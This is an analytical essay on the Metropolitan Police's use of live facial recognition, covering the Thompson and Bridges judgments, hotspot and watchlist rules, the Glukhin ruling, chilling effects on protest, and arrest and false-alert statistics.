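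| Protective security operations | Critical national infrastructure, or a public event where intelligence points to a threat | People with terrorism convictions, suspects in offences that threaten public safety, and several other groups | 13, all at events |
| Specific intelligence | A place where police expect a particular person to be | The people whom the intelligence concerns | None |

The third use case comes closest to ordinary detective work, since it starts with one person and a reason to expect them somewhere. The Met recorded no deployments of this kind. That may be sensible, because two officers can wait for one man if they know where he will be. But it means nearly all scanning in London falls under the use case with the loosest link between the place and the people police want.

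A crime hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for that part of London. Police may judge this from crime data, intelligence or "operational experience as to future criminality". In practice, the Met divides the map into a fixed grid of hexagons with 200-metre sides. It scores each hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, how harmful they were and how many days they happened on, then adjusts the score for the neighbouring hexagons. The fixed grid restrains commanders, who can't draw a hotspot around a particular square they want to scan.

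However, the top quarter is measured within each local command area, so a quarter of the quietest part of London qualifies along with a quarter of the most violent. A "hotspot" therefore need not have much crime by London standards. The rule also spreads the cameras across the city. Police Professional's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* counts 203 hotspot deployments across all 32 boroughs in the year to September 2025, and the 2026 log includes Richmond station and Sloane Square.

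At a crime hotspot the watchlist may contain:

- people whom the local command suspects of an offence of a type common in that hotspot;
- people suspected of a serious crime;
- anyone wanted by the courts;
- people under court orders that they could be arrested for breaching, if the order relates to a type of offence common in that hotspot;
- offenders whom the authorities supervise under public protection arrangements.

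The police choose the hotspot's offence types from a list of eleven. The list covers most crime, including theft, drugs, fraud, damage to property and immigration offences as well as violence. In 2024 the Met dropped some vaguer watchlist categories, such as "associates" of people on the watchlist. Big Brother Watch says the Met also removed "victims", but police can still add a victim of serious crime if they have specific intelligence that the person will be in the area and need to find them for an investigation or for their own safety.

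### Who has to agree

An officer who wants a deployment applies on a standard form, and an authorising officer must be satisfied that the deployment fits a use case, that nothing less intrusive would work and that it strikes a fair balance. A central group chaired by a deputy assistant commissioner decides which hotspots get the equipment. On the day, a "Gold" commander is in overall charge, and a "Silver" commander runs the operation and can stop it at any time. Officers keep logs throughout.

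The Met argued that these steps limit discretion because a more senior officer has to approve each written justification, Computer Weekly reported. Holgate and Farbey agreed, calling the chain of command "a far cry" from one officer's whim or malice.

They were right about the danger Lord Bingham had described, of an official who acts on a personal grudge. An officer who wanted to use a scanning van to find his former girlfriend would have to get her onto a watchlist and persuade several colleagues to send the van to her street. The paperwork therefore provides some of the protection against personal misuse that the need for a team of 17 agents used to provide. But everyone involved belongs to the same force, which also wrote the rules it must obey, so the paperwork offers little protection against a bad policy from the top. Garbett (2026), a member of the London Assembly, makes the related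 objection in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that no Act of Parliament specifically allows police to use the technology.

### How much of London the police can scan

Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the claimants in the 2026 case, argued that the rules let the Met put cameras in almost any busy place. Their evidence came from Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London who normally works on health care. Using public crime data, he estimated that 47 percent of the Met's territory could count as a crime hotspot and that another 38 percent lay within 300 metres of one, for a total of 85 percent.

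Lindsey Chiswick, the Met's director of performance and insight, replied that Utley had counted back gardens, private buildings and the River Thames, as well as everything within 300 metres of a hotspot, when the policy allows only access routes. By the Met's own modelling, hotspots cover 25 percent of London, and the parts of them where officers could physically set up cameras cover 7.6 percent. Utley then looked only at roads, tracks, paths and roadsides. He found 52 percent of them inside hotspots and 10 percent on access routes, or 62 percent in total.

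The gap between these figures exaggerates the disagreement. Utley's 62 percent is a share of London's streets, while the Met's 7.6 percent is a share of all its land, most of which is unusable for a camera van. If hotspots cover a quarter of London and streets take up about the same share of land inside hotspots as outside, the Met could deploy on about a quarter of the streets, before counting access routes. Utley's 62 percent should be compared with that quarter, not with 7.6 percent.

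The rest of the gap probably comes from the words "and/or" in the definition. An area qualifies if it is in the top quarter for crime or in the top quarter for rising crime. Depending on how much those two groups overlap, together they could cover anywhere from a quarter to half of London. Utley's 47 percent is near the top of that range, and the Met's 25 percent is at the bottom. The Met seems to select a quarter of the hexagons by a single score, whereas Utley calculated how much of London the wording would allow.

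The judges considered none of this relevant and refused to admit his reports. They reasoned that Utley had examined one part of one use case and ignored the other requirements, such as the rules on watchlists and the proportionality assessment. More fundamentally, they saw "no inherent link" between the area a policy covers and whether it is lawful. A policy could cover most of London and still limit officers' discretion with clear rules. The Met had chosen the top quarter rather than, say, the top tenth, and the claimants had not challenged that choice.

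This follows from the legal meaning of arbitrariness, but the argument is incomplete. Lord Sumption's example of a broad rule that leaves nothing to whim obliges officials to act in every case, whereas the Met's rule only permits them to act. About 15,000 hexagons of that size fit into London, so roughly 3,800 are hotspots. The 203 deployments in a year could reach at most about one in 19 of them, so police must use something other than the definition to choose which ones. By the end of August 2026, they had gone to North End in Croydon 25 times that year, while most hotspots presumably had no deployments. There may be good reasons for that, but they lie in the decisions of the central group and the authorising officers, and the public cannot find them in the policy.

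The claimants complained about deployments in busy places, but their solicitors never asked Utley to study how many people pass through each area. Chiswick answered that police also scan quiet hotspots, such as Thornton Heath, where about 9 faces a minute passed the camera, compared with 97 at the Westfield shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush. She also listed busy places that would not qualify as hotspots, including Knightsbridge. On 13 April 2026, eight days before the judgment, the Met logged a crime hotspot deployment on Brompton Road in Knightsbridge. This suggests that a place's status can change without the public knowing why. It does not prove her wrong, because crime there may have risen or the van may have stood on an access route to a nearby hotspot.

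### One list for the whole city

The claimants also argued that the Met had used the same watchlist in different places, which would suggest that it puts cameras somewhere and hopes a wanted person walks by. Their evidence was that some lists from 2023 and 2024 had exactly the same number of names. The judges agreed that with lists of 10,000 to 17,000 names this was "not easily explicable as coincidence", but they drew no conclusion because the claimants had not properly included the point in their case. In any event, the point would concern how police apply the policy, not whether the policy is clear enough to count as law.

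The 2026 log includes more matches of this kind. On 31 March the lists for Dagenham Heathway and Seven Sisters Road each had 17,895 names, and on 4 September those for Clapham Junction and Walworth Road each had 18,519. But these matches are weaker evidence of reuse than they look, because when police scanned two hotspots on the same day in 2026, the lengths of the two lists nearly always differed by fewer than 50 names, and on seven days by just one. With differences that small, a few exact matches are likely by chance.

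The small differences in watchlist length are better evidence for the claimants' underlying complaint than the matches. If police built each list around local suspects and local types of crime, the lists for Wimbledon and the Strand should differ considerably in length, but on 30 July they had 18,005 and 18,006 names. The obvious explanation is that police use one list for all of London and make small changes for each place. The lengths alone cannot settle this, and the Met deletes the lists within 24 hours. *Just saying*, by Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, points out that this routine deletion protects the people on the lists but also prevents anyone outside the police from checking how officers compiled them.

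A common list would mostly comply with the policy. The Met's barrister accepted that three of the five hotspot categories have no connection to the location: suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts and offenders under public protection arrangements. Holgate and Farbey saw no harm in this, reasoning that as long as the list could locate some people, adding others with no link to the area would not intrude further on innocent passers-by. It was not for them to decide whether this was effective policing.

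A longer watchlist changes the scan itself very little, although it produces more false alerts. It also makes a deployment easier to justify, since police can expect to find somebody from a list of 18,000 in almost any crowd. With a list of 50 local suspects, they would have to explain why those 50 might come to that street. Oswald and colleagues say they would accept a catch-all list at an airport but would expect more precision in a city centre or a residential street.

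In January 2020, the Met planned watchlists of up to 2,500 people for each deployment, mostly suspects in serious violence, gun and knife crime and child sexual exploitation (Tony Thompson, *MPS announces operational use of live facial recognition*, Police Professional, 2020). The lists are now about seven times as long, and the written rules set no maximum.

### What the judges did not decide

The claimants' barrister said expressly that they were not arguing that the Met's scanning was disproportionate, and he did not criticise the policy's guidance on proportionality. The claimants also accepted that the police have the power to use the technology and may be justified in using it at places such as football stadiums. The judges therefore did not consider whether a top quarter is too generous, whether shoplifters belong on a watchlist or whether any particular deployment justified the burden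 on the people scanned. They decided only that the rules were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

The Met had an advantage on that question, as the barrister Hannah Slarks notes in Panopticon's *AI and Policing*, because it had read *Bridges* and knew what had troubled the Court of Appeal. (Members of Slarks's chambers represented the Met.) Slarks concludes that public bodies can most easily defend their processes if they have detailed and carefully drafted policies. This is useful advice, but it also indicates the limits of the legality test. The test makes a police force think about its criteria and publish them, which a well-advised force can do without scanning fewer people.

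William Page, who teaches at Birmingham Law School, criticises the case on Inforrm, a media law blog, and directs much of his criticism at the claimants. He says they missed an opportunity by barely arguing that the Met deploys the cameras disproportionately in areas where many people from ethnic minorities live. The judges had said that a policy with discriminatory effects could fail the legality test, so a well-prepared argument might have succeeded. The Met's policy tells authorising officers that they "should consider" the effect on particular groups, but Page doubts this is enough to prevent racially biased choices of location.

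Such bias would be harder to prove than it may seem. The Met picks the top quarter within each command area, which by design spreads hotspots across richer and poorer parts of London. Any bias would have to come from the choice among hotspots, or from the crime data. If officers search Black people more often, they will record more drug and weapon offences in the places where Black people live, and those places will score higher. The pattern of manual stops could then influence where police deploy the cameras, even though the cameras scan every passer-by in the same way.

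Page also regrets that the judges did not examine the reused watchlists or permanent cameras. The Met had already fitted fixed cameras in part of Croydon, but the judges said it would be speculation to consider what might follow from such systems. This was orthodox, since courts normally rule on the facts in front of them. But the policy's limits depend heavily on the van staying in one place for only a few hours. An authorising officer can ask whether a deployment on Saturday afternoon is justified, but that question makes much less sense for a camera that stays on a lamp post all year.

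Oswald and colleagues read the judgment as a list of questions that the judges hoped someone else would take up, and they want an independent regulator that can check what officers do in practice. That seems a better remedy than another similar lawsuit, because an inspector with access to the forms, the lists and the central group's decisions could see how police choose among thousands of permitted places, while a judge reviewing a policy sees only the criteria.

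Thompson said after the ruling that he intended to appeal. In June 2026 Big Brother Watch was still raising money for the appeal through its Crowdfunder campaign, *STOP mass facial recognition surveillance*, which had collected nearly £89,000. According to the Metropolitan Police website, the policy remains in force during an annual review, which was due to produce updated documents by March 2026.

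### Officers choosing again

In the Met's new handheld trial, the officer on the street again makes the initial choice of whom to target. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* page describes operator-initiated facial recognition as a tool for officers "who decide they need to take an image". Without a hotspot, deployment plan or central group, one officer picks one person, as the officer who stopped Gillan did.

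The app also removes a practical restraint on officers. When someone refused to give a name, an officer used to have to let the matter go or make an arrest. An arrest could take up much of a shift, so officers made one only if the reason seemed worth the trouble. Photographing someone takes seconds. The Home Office is right that this can spare people a trip to the police station, but officers may also photograph many people they would never have bothered to arrest.

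During the trial, only a small number of trained officers have the app. They may use it to identify someone for a law enforcement purpose or to assess whether someone they have arrested or detained poses a risk to themselves or others. How closely this resembles stopping people on a hunch will depend on what reason an officer must have before taking the picture, and on whether the Met records the ethnicity of the people photographed. We know about the ethnic gap in stop and search only because police record the ethnicity of the people they stop.

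## Whether brief scans of many people add up to a serious intrusion

An officer who photographs someone with the handheld app, or stops them and asks for a name, intrudes quite heavily on one person, while a scanning van intrudes very lightly on thousands. Whether using the van is proportionate depends on how a court compares the two, and especially on whether the court adds the light intrusions together.

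### How the Court of Appeal counted

Ed Bridges complained that South Wales Police had scanned him twice in Cardiff, once on a shopping street just before Christmas 2017 and once in March 2018, while he was protesting outside an arms fair. The High Court thought both deployments struck a fair balance. The police had publicised them and run the cameras for a limited time in a limited area. Officers made two arrests during the first deployment, and during the second they identified someone who had made a bomb threat at the same event a year earlier. Nobody tried to identify Bridges, and the software discarded his data almost at once.

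On appeal, Bridges's barrister argued that the High Court should have counted the effect on everyone who walked past, not just on Bridges. The Court of Appeal gave two answers in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), although it did not need to give either because it had already found the scanning unlawful for lack of clear rules. The narrower answer was that Bridges had complained about two particular deployments and his own rights. If somebody challenged a general measure, such as a policy or an Act of Parliament, it might well be right to weigh its effect on everyone. The much broader answer was that the effect on each of the other passers-by was as negligible as the effect on Bridges, and did not become weightier because there were many of them. The judges wrote that "it is not a question of simple multiplication" but one of judgment.

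The Metropolitan Police's own policy requires officers to consider how many people a deployment affects. The more people it affects, and the more seriously, the less likely it is to be proportionate. Holgate and Farbey praised this rule in 2026 for recognising concerns about "sheer numbers", although earlier in the same judgment they repeated the *Bridges* view that numbers add no weight.

The two views can be partly reconciled. A judge hearing Bridges's claim had to decide whether the police had violated one man's rights, whereas an officer who authorises a deployment should consider everyone on the street. But this does not settle how a court should treat a policy for scanning a whole city. The Court of Appeal thought it might be right to count everyone when a claimant challenges such a policy. *Thompson* was such a challenge, but the claimants did not argue proportionality.

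The broader answer in *Bridges* also treats losses and benefits differently, because the judges weighed the benefit to everybody in Cardiff against the loss to one man. Some of that benefit is also spread thinly. The Met's officers may count the reassurance that a deployment gives people, though each shopper presumably gets only a little. If tiny losses of privacy do not add up, it is hard to see why tiny amounts of reassurance should.

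### Adding up small intrusions

Simmons's equation treats lost privacy as a cost, which implies that the losses from many scans add up. Suppose police looking for wanted people on a busy street stop 100 innocent people when they work from descriptions. With facial recognition cameras, they scan 30,000 people and stop one innocent person. The cameras replace 99 stops with 30,000 scans, so they do less harm if one stop is worse than about 300 scans. Most people would probably rather walk past the cameras 300 times than prove their identity to an officer once.

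Adding up the intrusions favours the cameras if they replace manual stops. They mostly don't, because no force was stopping people to check them against a list of 18,000 names. The scans are therefore an extra intrusion, which the police have to justify by the people they find.

The size of the crowd matters less than the Met's rule suggests. If police scan ten times as many people, they impose ten times the total intrusion but should also find about ten times as many wanted people. The balance between the two depends on the share of passers-by whom the police have good reason to find. A quiet street where one person in 500 is wanted for a violent offence is a better place to scan than a crowded one where the figure is one in 5,000.

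This way of counting therefore supports a legal limit on where police scan and whom they look for. It gives little support to deliberate inefficiency, because extra labour would reduce the number of deployments without directing the remaining ones to better streets. A charge for each face scanned would do more, because it would give police a reason to avoid streets where they expect to find few of the people they are looking for.

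Repeated scans of one person, unlike single scans of many people, can reveal a routine if the templates are kept. Someone who works at North End in Croydon, one of the Met's regular sites, may have passed the cameras dozens of times in 2026. If the software deletes her template each time, the police know no more about her after the last scan than after the first. If it kept the templates, they would have a record of when she goes to work and which days she stays at home. In *Chatrie*, the US Supreme Court was concerned with a stored record of this kind.

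### Ignoring intrusions below a threshold

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a well-known argument against adding up small harms in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagines that Jones is suffering painful electric shocks after an accident at a television station, and that rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks they should do so however many millions are watching, because no viewer's loss is comparable to Jones's suffering.

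The broader answer in *Bridges* resembles this. If the police are looking for a man who has raped several women, the trifling effect on each passer-by should not stop them, whether they scan a thousand people or a million. But the argument depends on there being someone like Jones, who faces a grave harm. When the police are looking for a shoplifter, the shop's loss is small too, so there is no grave harm to take priority over the small ones. Such a threshold supports a list of serious offences like the EU's, but it does not obviously support the Met's list of offence types, which includes theft and damage to property.

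The argument that many small intrusions don't add up to a serious one works only when they fall on different people. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each turn up the current on a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. No torturer makes any victim noticeably worse off, but together they leave every victim in agony. Similarly, a court that judged each camera separately could miss a serious intrusion on a person who passes cameras all day, if the police were linking the results.

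Judges already use thresholds, though not consistently. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that watching a public place on camera without recording does not by itself interfere with private life, but that making a systematic or permanent record may. English judges treat even a fleeting face scan as an interference, but give it almost no weight when they assess proportionality.

Some campaigners would reject the idea of adding up scans. Collings (2026), in *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, objects that live scanning treats everyone as a suspect by default. If that is a wrong, it wrongs the first passer-by as much as the ten-thousandth, so the number of people scanned hardly matters. Hadjimatheou argued that police cannot single anyone out by treating everyone alike, which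 seems right about the scan itself.

### The capacity to identify everyone

UK Police Law Blog's *Let's face it* begins its account of *Bridges* by suggesting that there could be nothing wrong with posting scores of officers with perfect memories at a public gathering to look out for 800 wanted people. It then asks why a computer should not do the same job more cheaply.

If only the effect on each passer-by matters, this is hard to answer. The computer may even be preferable, since it forgets the faces of people who are not on the list and the officers would not. But no force has ever had officers like these, so a government that buys the computer gains a new power. Some people object to that power whether or not the police misuse it.

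The philosopher Philip Pettit gave this kind of objection a theoretical basis in *Republicanism* (1997). A slave with a kind master is not free even if the master never interferes, because the master could do so whenever he liked. By analogy, people whom the police could identify anywhere depend on the police choosing not to. On this view, the seriousness of the intrusion depends on how many cameras and stored photographs there are and how easily police could connect them, not on how many scans they run on a given day.

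Live facial recognition can expand quickly, as it did in Moscow. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the city had it on more than 3,000 cameras in September 2017 and on all of its roughly 175,000 cameras three years later.

Of the four ways of counting, only this one gives deliberate inefficiency much support, and the useful kind of inefficiency would be in the equipment. A van with a crew can scan one street at a time, while software on a city's existing cameras could scan every street at once. A law that kept facial recognition off ordinary cameras would preserve that practical limit, whereas extra paperwork for each van would do little to limit scanning capacity.

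One objection is that governments hold many dangerous powers, including armies, and people mostly rely on law and elections to control them. Pettit would not disagree, because he objects to power that nobody can check, and a police force that answers to an independent judge is not much like a slave's master. So the argument justifies keeping the police less capable only if the legal checks are likely to fail, or if a later government could easily remove them.

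The British judges Holgate and Farbey declined to consider the argument because they would not speculate about future camera systems. The European Court of Human Rights went a little further in *Gaughran* (2020), a case about a man convicted of drink-driving in Northern Ireland. It held that police interfere with private life by storing someone's photograph when they could apply facial recognition to it.

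### Glukhin v Russia

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who was facing up to five years in prison over peaceful protests. Police found photographs and a video of him on Telegram and identified him within two days, although his name did not appear in them. A week after his journey they arrested him at an underground station. He said they told him that the facial recognition cameras had spotted him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for not notifying the authorities before demonstrating with a "quickly (de)assembled object", meaning the cardboard figure.

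The Russian government neither admitted nor denied using facial recognition, and Russian law did not require police to keep a record of it. The European judges inferred that the police had used it, since nobody had offered another explanation for how fast they found Glukhin. The judges called the measures "particularly intrusive" and said that live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification. Russia had very little justification, because the offence was minor and nobody claimed that Glukhin had endangered anyone. The data also revealed his political opinions, which the Convention protects more strongly than most personal information. The judges found violations of his rights to private life and to freedom of expression, and said that using the technology to identify and arrest peaceful protesters could discourage other people from protesting.

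Cocito (2024), writing on the blog Strasbourg Observers, reads the ruling as forbidding blanket use of the technology against protesters unless there are detailed rules and safeguards. The ruling may be stricter than that. The judges had "strong doubts" about the Russian rules, but they decided the case on the ground that there was no pressing need to find Glukhin, which better rules would not have changed. However, they said expressly that they were not deciding whether police use of facial recognition can be justified in general.

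The judges also weighed only the intrusion on Glukhin himself. If live cameras found him, they scanned everyone else who passed through the stations too, but the judges did not consider those passengers. *Glukhin* is therefore easier to reconcile with *Bridges* than its language suggests. Both courts measured the effect on one person, which was negligible in *Bridges*, where the police were not looking for him, and severe in *Glukhin*, where they were. Neither case settles whether brief scans of many people add up to a serious intrusion.

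The expense of older surveillance methods would have protected Glukhin only in part. The police were willing to do a lot of work over a €283 fine. For one station, they asked for 20 minutes of footage from each of 22 cameras, more than seven hours in total. But no amount of that work would have let them identify a stranger in a photograph or find out where in the underground he would be a week later.

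### Anonymity in a crowd as a shared good

The judges in *Glukhin* quoted a 2020 report by the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, who observed that people at assemblies have traditionally had some protection against being singled out or identified. People in a crowd give one another this protection. If the more cautious marchers stay at home, the crowd is smaller and the rest are more conspicuous, including those who don't mind the cameras. The political scientist Priscilla Regan made a similar argument about privacy in general in *Legislating Privacy* (1995), treating it as something a society needs in common as well as an individual interest.

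On this view, the loss comes from how people respond to one another, so the Court of Appeal was wrong to look at each passer-by separately, even if it was right that adding up the separate effects is no better.

A live deployment under the Met's rules takes away less anonymity than it may seem to, because the police learn nothing about marchers who are not on the watchlist. An officer who films a march with an ordinary video camera and later runs the faces through a database could learn much more. The High Commissioner therefore wanted authorities to avoid recording assemblies in most cases, and to search existing recordings only for people suspected of serious crimes. A ban on live scanning at protests that still allowed retrospective searches would leave much of the problem unsolved.

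Marchers could protect themselves with masks, but that can attract attention too. Silkie Carlo, one of the claimants in *Thompson*, said that an officer at a deployment in February 2024 tried to stop a passer-by with a covered face and called the covering "suspicious activity". The High Court refused to admit this evidence because it concerned how police apply the policy, not the policy itself.

Anonymity in crowds used to depend on police inefficiency, since no force could identify 10,000 marchers by hand. But legislators who want to protect it today can do so directly. Liberty argues in *Facial recognition* that police should never use the technology at protests. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public body that made submissions in *Thompson*, asks only for a higher justification there. The Met first used live facial recognition at a protest in mid-May 2026, at a "Unite the Kingdom"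 demonstration, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026).

### What people say they would do

Scanning endangers anonymity in public only if it changes how people behave. Privacy International warns that people who know the police are watching may avoid protests or certain groups, but offers no figures.

The best British figures come from the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). In January 2025 researchers invited 9,676 members of a randomly recruited panel in England and Wales to answer an online questionnaire, and 3,920 adults (40 percent) did. The researchers asked them whether police use of live facial recognition in a particular public area would affect their decision to go there.

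- 67 percent said it would make no difference.
- 17 percent would consider avoiding the area or spending less time there.
- 4 percent would avoid it completely.
- 8 percent would be more willing to go.
- 5 percent were not sure.

If 30,000 shoppers did exactly as they said, 1,200 would stay away, another 5,100 would consider it, and 2,400 would be keener to come. A fifth of the public is a lot of people to discourage from a lawful activity, even slightly. People from ethnic minorities were more likely to say they would avoid the area or consider avoiding it.

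The question was about entering a public area, though, and someone who would happily shop near a facial recognition van might not join a march that passed one. The Home Office did ask whether police should use live facial recognition at protests, and 64 percent found it acceptable, compared with 61 percent for high streets and 37 percent for residential streets. But the answers mostly reflect what people think of cameras at other people's protests, since someone who never demonstrates can approve of them without being affected.

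The same caution applies to the surveys of general support. In the Home Office survey, 64 percent supported police using the technology and 11 percent opposed it, and POST says that independent researchers, including a team at King's College London, found similar results. Support was 81 percent among people who trusted the police completely and 30 percent among those who did not trust them at all. Researchers at the University of Reading found that trust in the police to use the technology responsibly fell from 63 percent in 2020 to about 55 percent in January 2026, although the later survey covered only England and Wales. They report in Policing Insight that almost 80 percent were still comfortable with watchlist searches in 2026, about the same as before.

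Public approval is not good evidence that scanning is harmless. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises a 2019 survey of four countries in which acceptance of facial recognition was highest in China, at 67 percent, followed by the United States at 50, Britain at 48 and Germany at 38. Few people would conclude that facial recognition intrudes least in China. Some respondents there may have been careful about what they told a researcher, and others may have got used to the technology. The Home Office said in November 2026 that ministers had drawn on the 3,920-person survey when planning Britain's new legal framework. They can learn from it which uses voters will tolerate, but not how many people will stay at home to avoid being scanned.

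### What people actually do

There is much less evidence about behaviour. Carlo told the High Court that she had been active in a republican group that organised a demonstration at the King's Coronation, but decided not to go after the Met announced that it would use facial recognition there. She also avoids the Notting Hill Carnival. These are real decisions rather than answers to a hypothetical question, but she runs a campaign against the technology, so her choices are a poor guide to how most people would behave.

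Interviews with protesters have the opposite bias. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026) studies Ugandans who campaign against EACOP, an oil pipeline through East Africa. All of the participants assumed that the state was watching them. One had changed phones three times because they suspected tapping, and said that police who arrested the group had files with their names, meetings and contacts. The participants kept protesting anyway, but the study would have missed anyone whom surveillance had frightened off. The participants were also worried about their phones rather than facial recognition.

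The closest thing to a measurement of facial recognition's effect on protest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, compares local governments' purchases of the technology with records of unrest. Local authorities bought more of it after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. This is good evidence that facial recognition can suppress protest. However, the study does not distinguish people who stayed at home out of fear from people the police had already caught, and Chinese protesters have far more to fear from being identified than British ones do.

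Evidence from the internet suggests that fear of surveillance alone can change what people do. Jonathon Penney reported in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism dropped suddenly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American online surveillance. Reading an encyclopaedia is lawful, and hardly anyone had been punished for it. But the revelations were worldwide news for months, so a facial recognition van on the high street, which gets much less publicity, may have a weaker effect.

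Researchers could test the effect in Britain fairly cheaply. The Met normally announces deployments beforehand, and many shopping streets have devices that count pedestrians, so researchers could compare the counts on scanning days with those on ordinary days and on similar streets nearby. Protests would be harder to study, because no two are alike and the police choose which ones to scan. Even on a shopping street, the total could barely change if the people most wary of the police stayed away and others took their place.

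## What live facial recognition delivers: scans, alerts, arrests and errors

A court has to weigh the scans against what the police find, however it counts them. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's statistician, Arturo Lonighi, analysed the Met's 130 deployments between 11 September 2024, when the current policy took effect, and 10 May 2025. Holgate and Farbey recorded his results. The cameras scanned 1,707,194 faces, and the watchlists averaged 15,537 people. The police identified 0.06 percent of the watchlist in an average deployment, 0.16 percent in the best and nobody in the worst.

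Since 0.06 percent of 15,537 is about nine people, and an average deployment scanned about 13,100 faces, the police scanned roughly 1,400 people for each one they found. (The percentage is rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1,300 to 1,500.)

### Faces scanned per arrest

By its own figures, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 and received 2,077 alerts, about one for every 1,450 faces. It counted 2,067 of those alerts as correct. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (Metropolitan Police, 2025) reports 962 arrests, or one for about every 3,100 faces scanned. Met data for most of 2025 show a similar ratio, with 1,010 arrests from 3.5 million faces.

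Lindsey Chiswick of the Met told the High Court that the force looks for places likely to attract the people it wants. If that works, the cameras should find more of them than chance would predict. If the 15,537 people on an average watchlist moved around like other Londoners, about 23 of them should turn up among 13,100 passers-by. The police found nine. This gives no support to the idea that wanted people gather in the chosen places. It does not prove that the places are badly chosen either, because the software misses some people, and others on the list must be in prison, abroad or careful about where they go.

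Outside London the yield has been much lower.

| Deployments | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 962 | about 3,100 | 10 |
| Met, Croydon fixed cameras, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 173 | about 2,700 | 1 |
| Essex Police, from August 2024 | about 2.5 million | over 120 | about 20,000 | not known |
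| British Transport Police, London stations, 2026 | over 500,000 | 0 | no arrests | 1 |

The Essex row combines the police's count of arrests with Big Brother Watch (2026)'s count of faces. The two cover slightly different periods, so the ratio is approximate. The last row comes from a trial at some of London's busiest railway stations. By late June, officers had scanned over 330,000 faces without a correct alert, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Carter (2026) reported in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* that the trial ended with more than half a million scans and no arrests.

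At the Met's rate, scanning half a million faces should have produced about 345 correct alerts. Commuters may be less likely to be wanted than shoppers in Croydon, but hardly by enough to explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that the transport police used a far shorter watchlist. If so, the result shows that capping the size of watchlists could leave the police scanning large crowds to find almost nobody.

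### Whom the police arrest

More than half of the Met's correct alerts, about 1,100 of 2,067, did not lead to an arrest. Big Brother Watch (2025) pointed out that most of the people flagged were not wanted. Many were presumably people under court orders whom officers stopped to check on. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, police stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. The software had identified all 30 correctly, so the Met also counts the other 27 stops as successes.

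The Met says that over a quarter of the 962 arrests concerned violence against women and girls, including rape, strangulation and domestic abuse. Its announcement gave no figure for the share of all serious offences. According to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*, 549 of those arrested were wanted by the courts, 347 were wanted by the Met, and 85 were in another group. These add up to 981, so the groups seem to overlap. "Wanted by the courts" covers anyone from a defendant who missed a hearing about a minor theft to one who fled a rape trial. A court judging proportionality would need to know how many there were of each.

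More than 1,000 of the first 1,400 or so people the Met arrested using live facial recognition were later charged or cautioned. This high proportion is to be expected, since most of them already had a case against them.

Without the cameras, police could hardly have made some arrests except through a chance meeting. In May 2024 a court gave Oghenekaro Adeda a suspended sentence for harassment and stalking, and banned him from using software to hide his internet history. Cameras in Lewisham picked him out 14 months later. Officers found a private browser on his phone, and he is serving 20 months. In Croydon, 37 of the 173 arrests were for breaches of court-imposed conditions. The cameras helped police enforce such orders more often. This is a different benefit from finding fugitives, and people who defend the technology rarely mention it.

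### False alerts and the length of the watchlist

In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Met's software on footage from real deployments. With a threshold of 0.6 and a watchlist of 10,000, the software produced a false alert for 0.017 percent of people not on the list, or about one in 6,000. With a watchlist of 1,000, the rate was 0.002 percent, or about one in 60,000.

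The tenfold difference is to be expected, because the software compares each passer-by with every face on the list, and each comparison could produce a false match. The chance of a false match in a single comparison was about one in 60 million. With 10,000 names on the list, the chance per passer-by is about one in 6,000. With the Met's average of 15,537 names, it is about one in 3,900, which would mean nearly 800 false alerts in a year of 3 million scans.

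The Met recorded ten false alerts, partly because it had raised the threshold to 0.64 in July 2024. But the field rate was already well below the laboratory rate before that. From January to early September 2024, when the threshold was mostly 0.6, the Met recorded one false alert per 33,435 faces, and 2.1 percent of all alerts were false. It counted none of its 453 alerts in the rest of that year as false.

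The way police classify alerts may explain some of the gap. They classified all 2,077 alerts as either correct (2,067) or false (ten), leaving none unresolved. Officers are very unlikely to have spoken to every person the software flagged, so they probably judged some alerts by comparing two photographs, which people do badly. This is unlikely to hide hundreds of errors, since officers would discover most mistakes when they spoke to people, but the true number of false alerts may be somewhat higher than ten.

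Live facial recognition software has improved so much that the early results some critics still quote no longer describe it. When South Wales Police scanned the crowds at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, 2,297 of 2,470 alerts were false. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Met's trials in 2018 and 2019, and could confirm that the software was right in only eight of 42 matches.

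The police know much less about the people the software misses than about its false alerts, because nobody notices a wanted person who walks past without setting off an alert. Testers can measure misses only by adding volunteers to a watchlist and having them walk past the cameras. So nobody can say how many wanted people a typical deployment misses, even though the Met can publish an impressively low rate of false alerts.

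### How many alerts are correct

The rate of false alerts per face does not tell an officer whether to believe the alert on the screen. That also depends on how common wanted people are in the crowd. The share of alerts that are correct is

(w × r) / (w × r + (1 − w) × f)

where w is the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, r is the chance that the software recognises such a person, and f is the chance of a false alert for anybody else.

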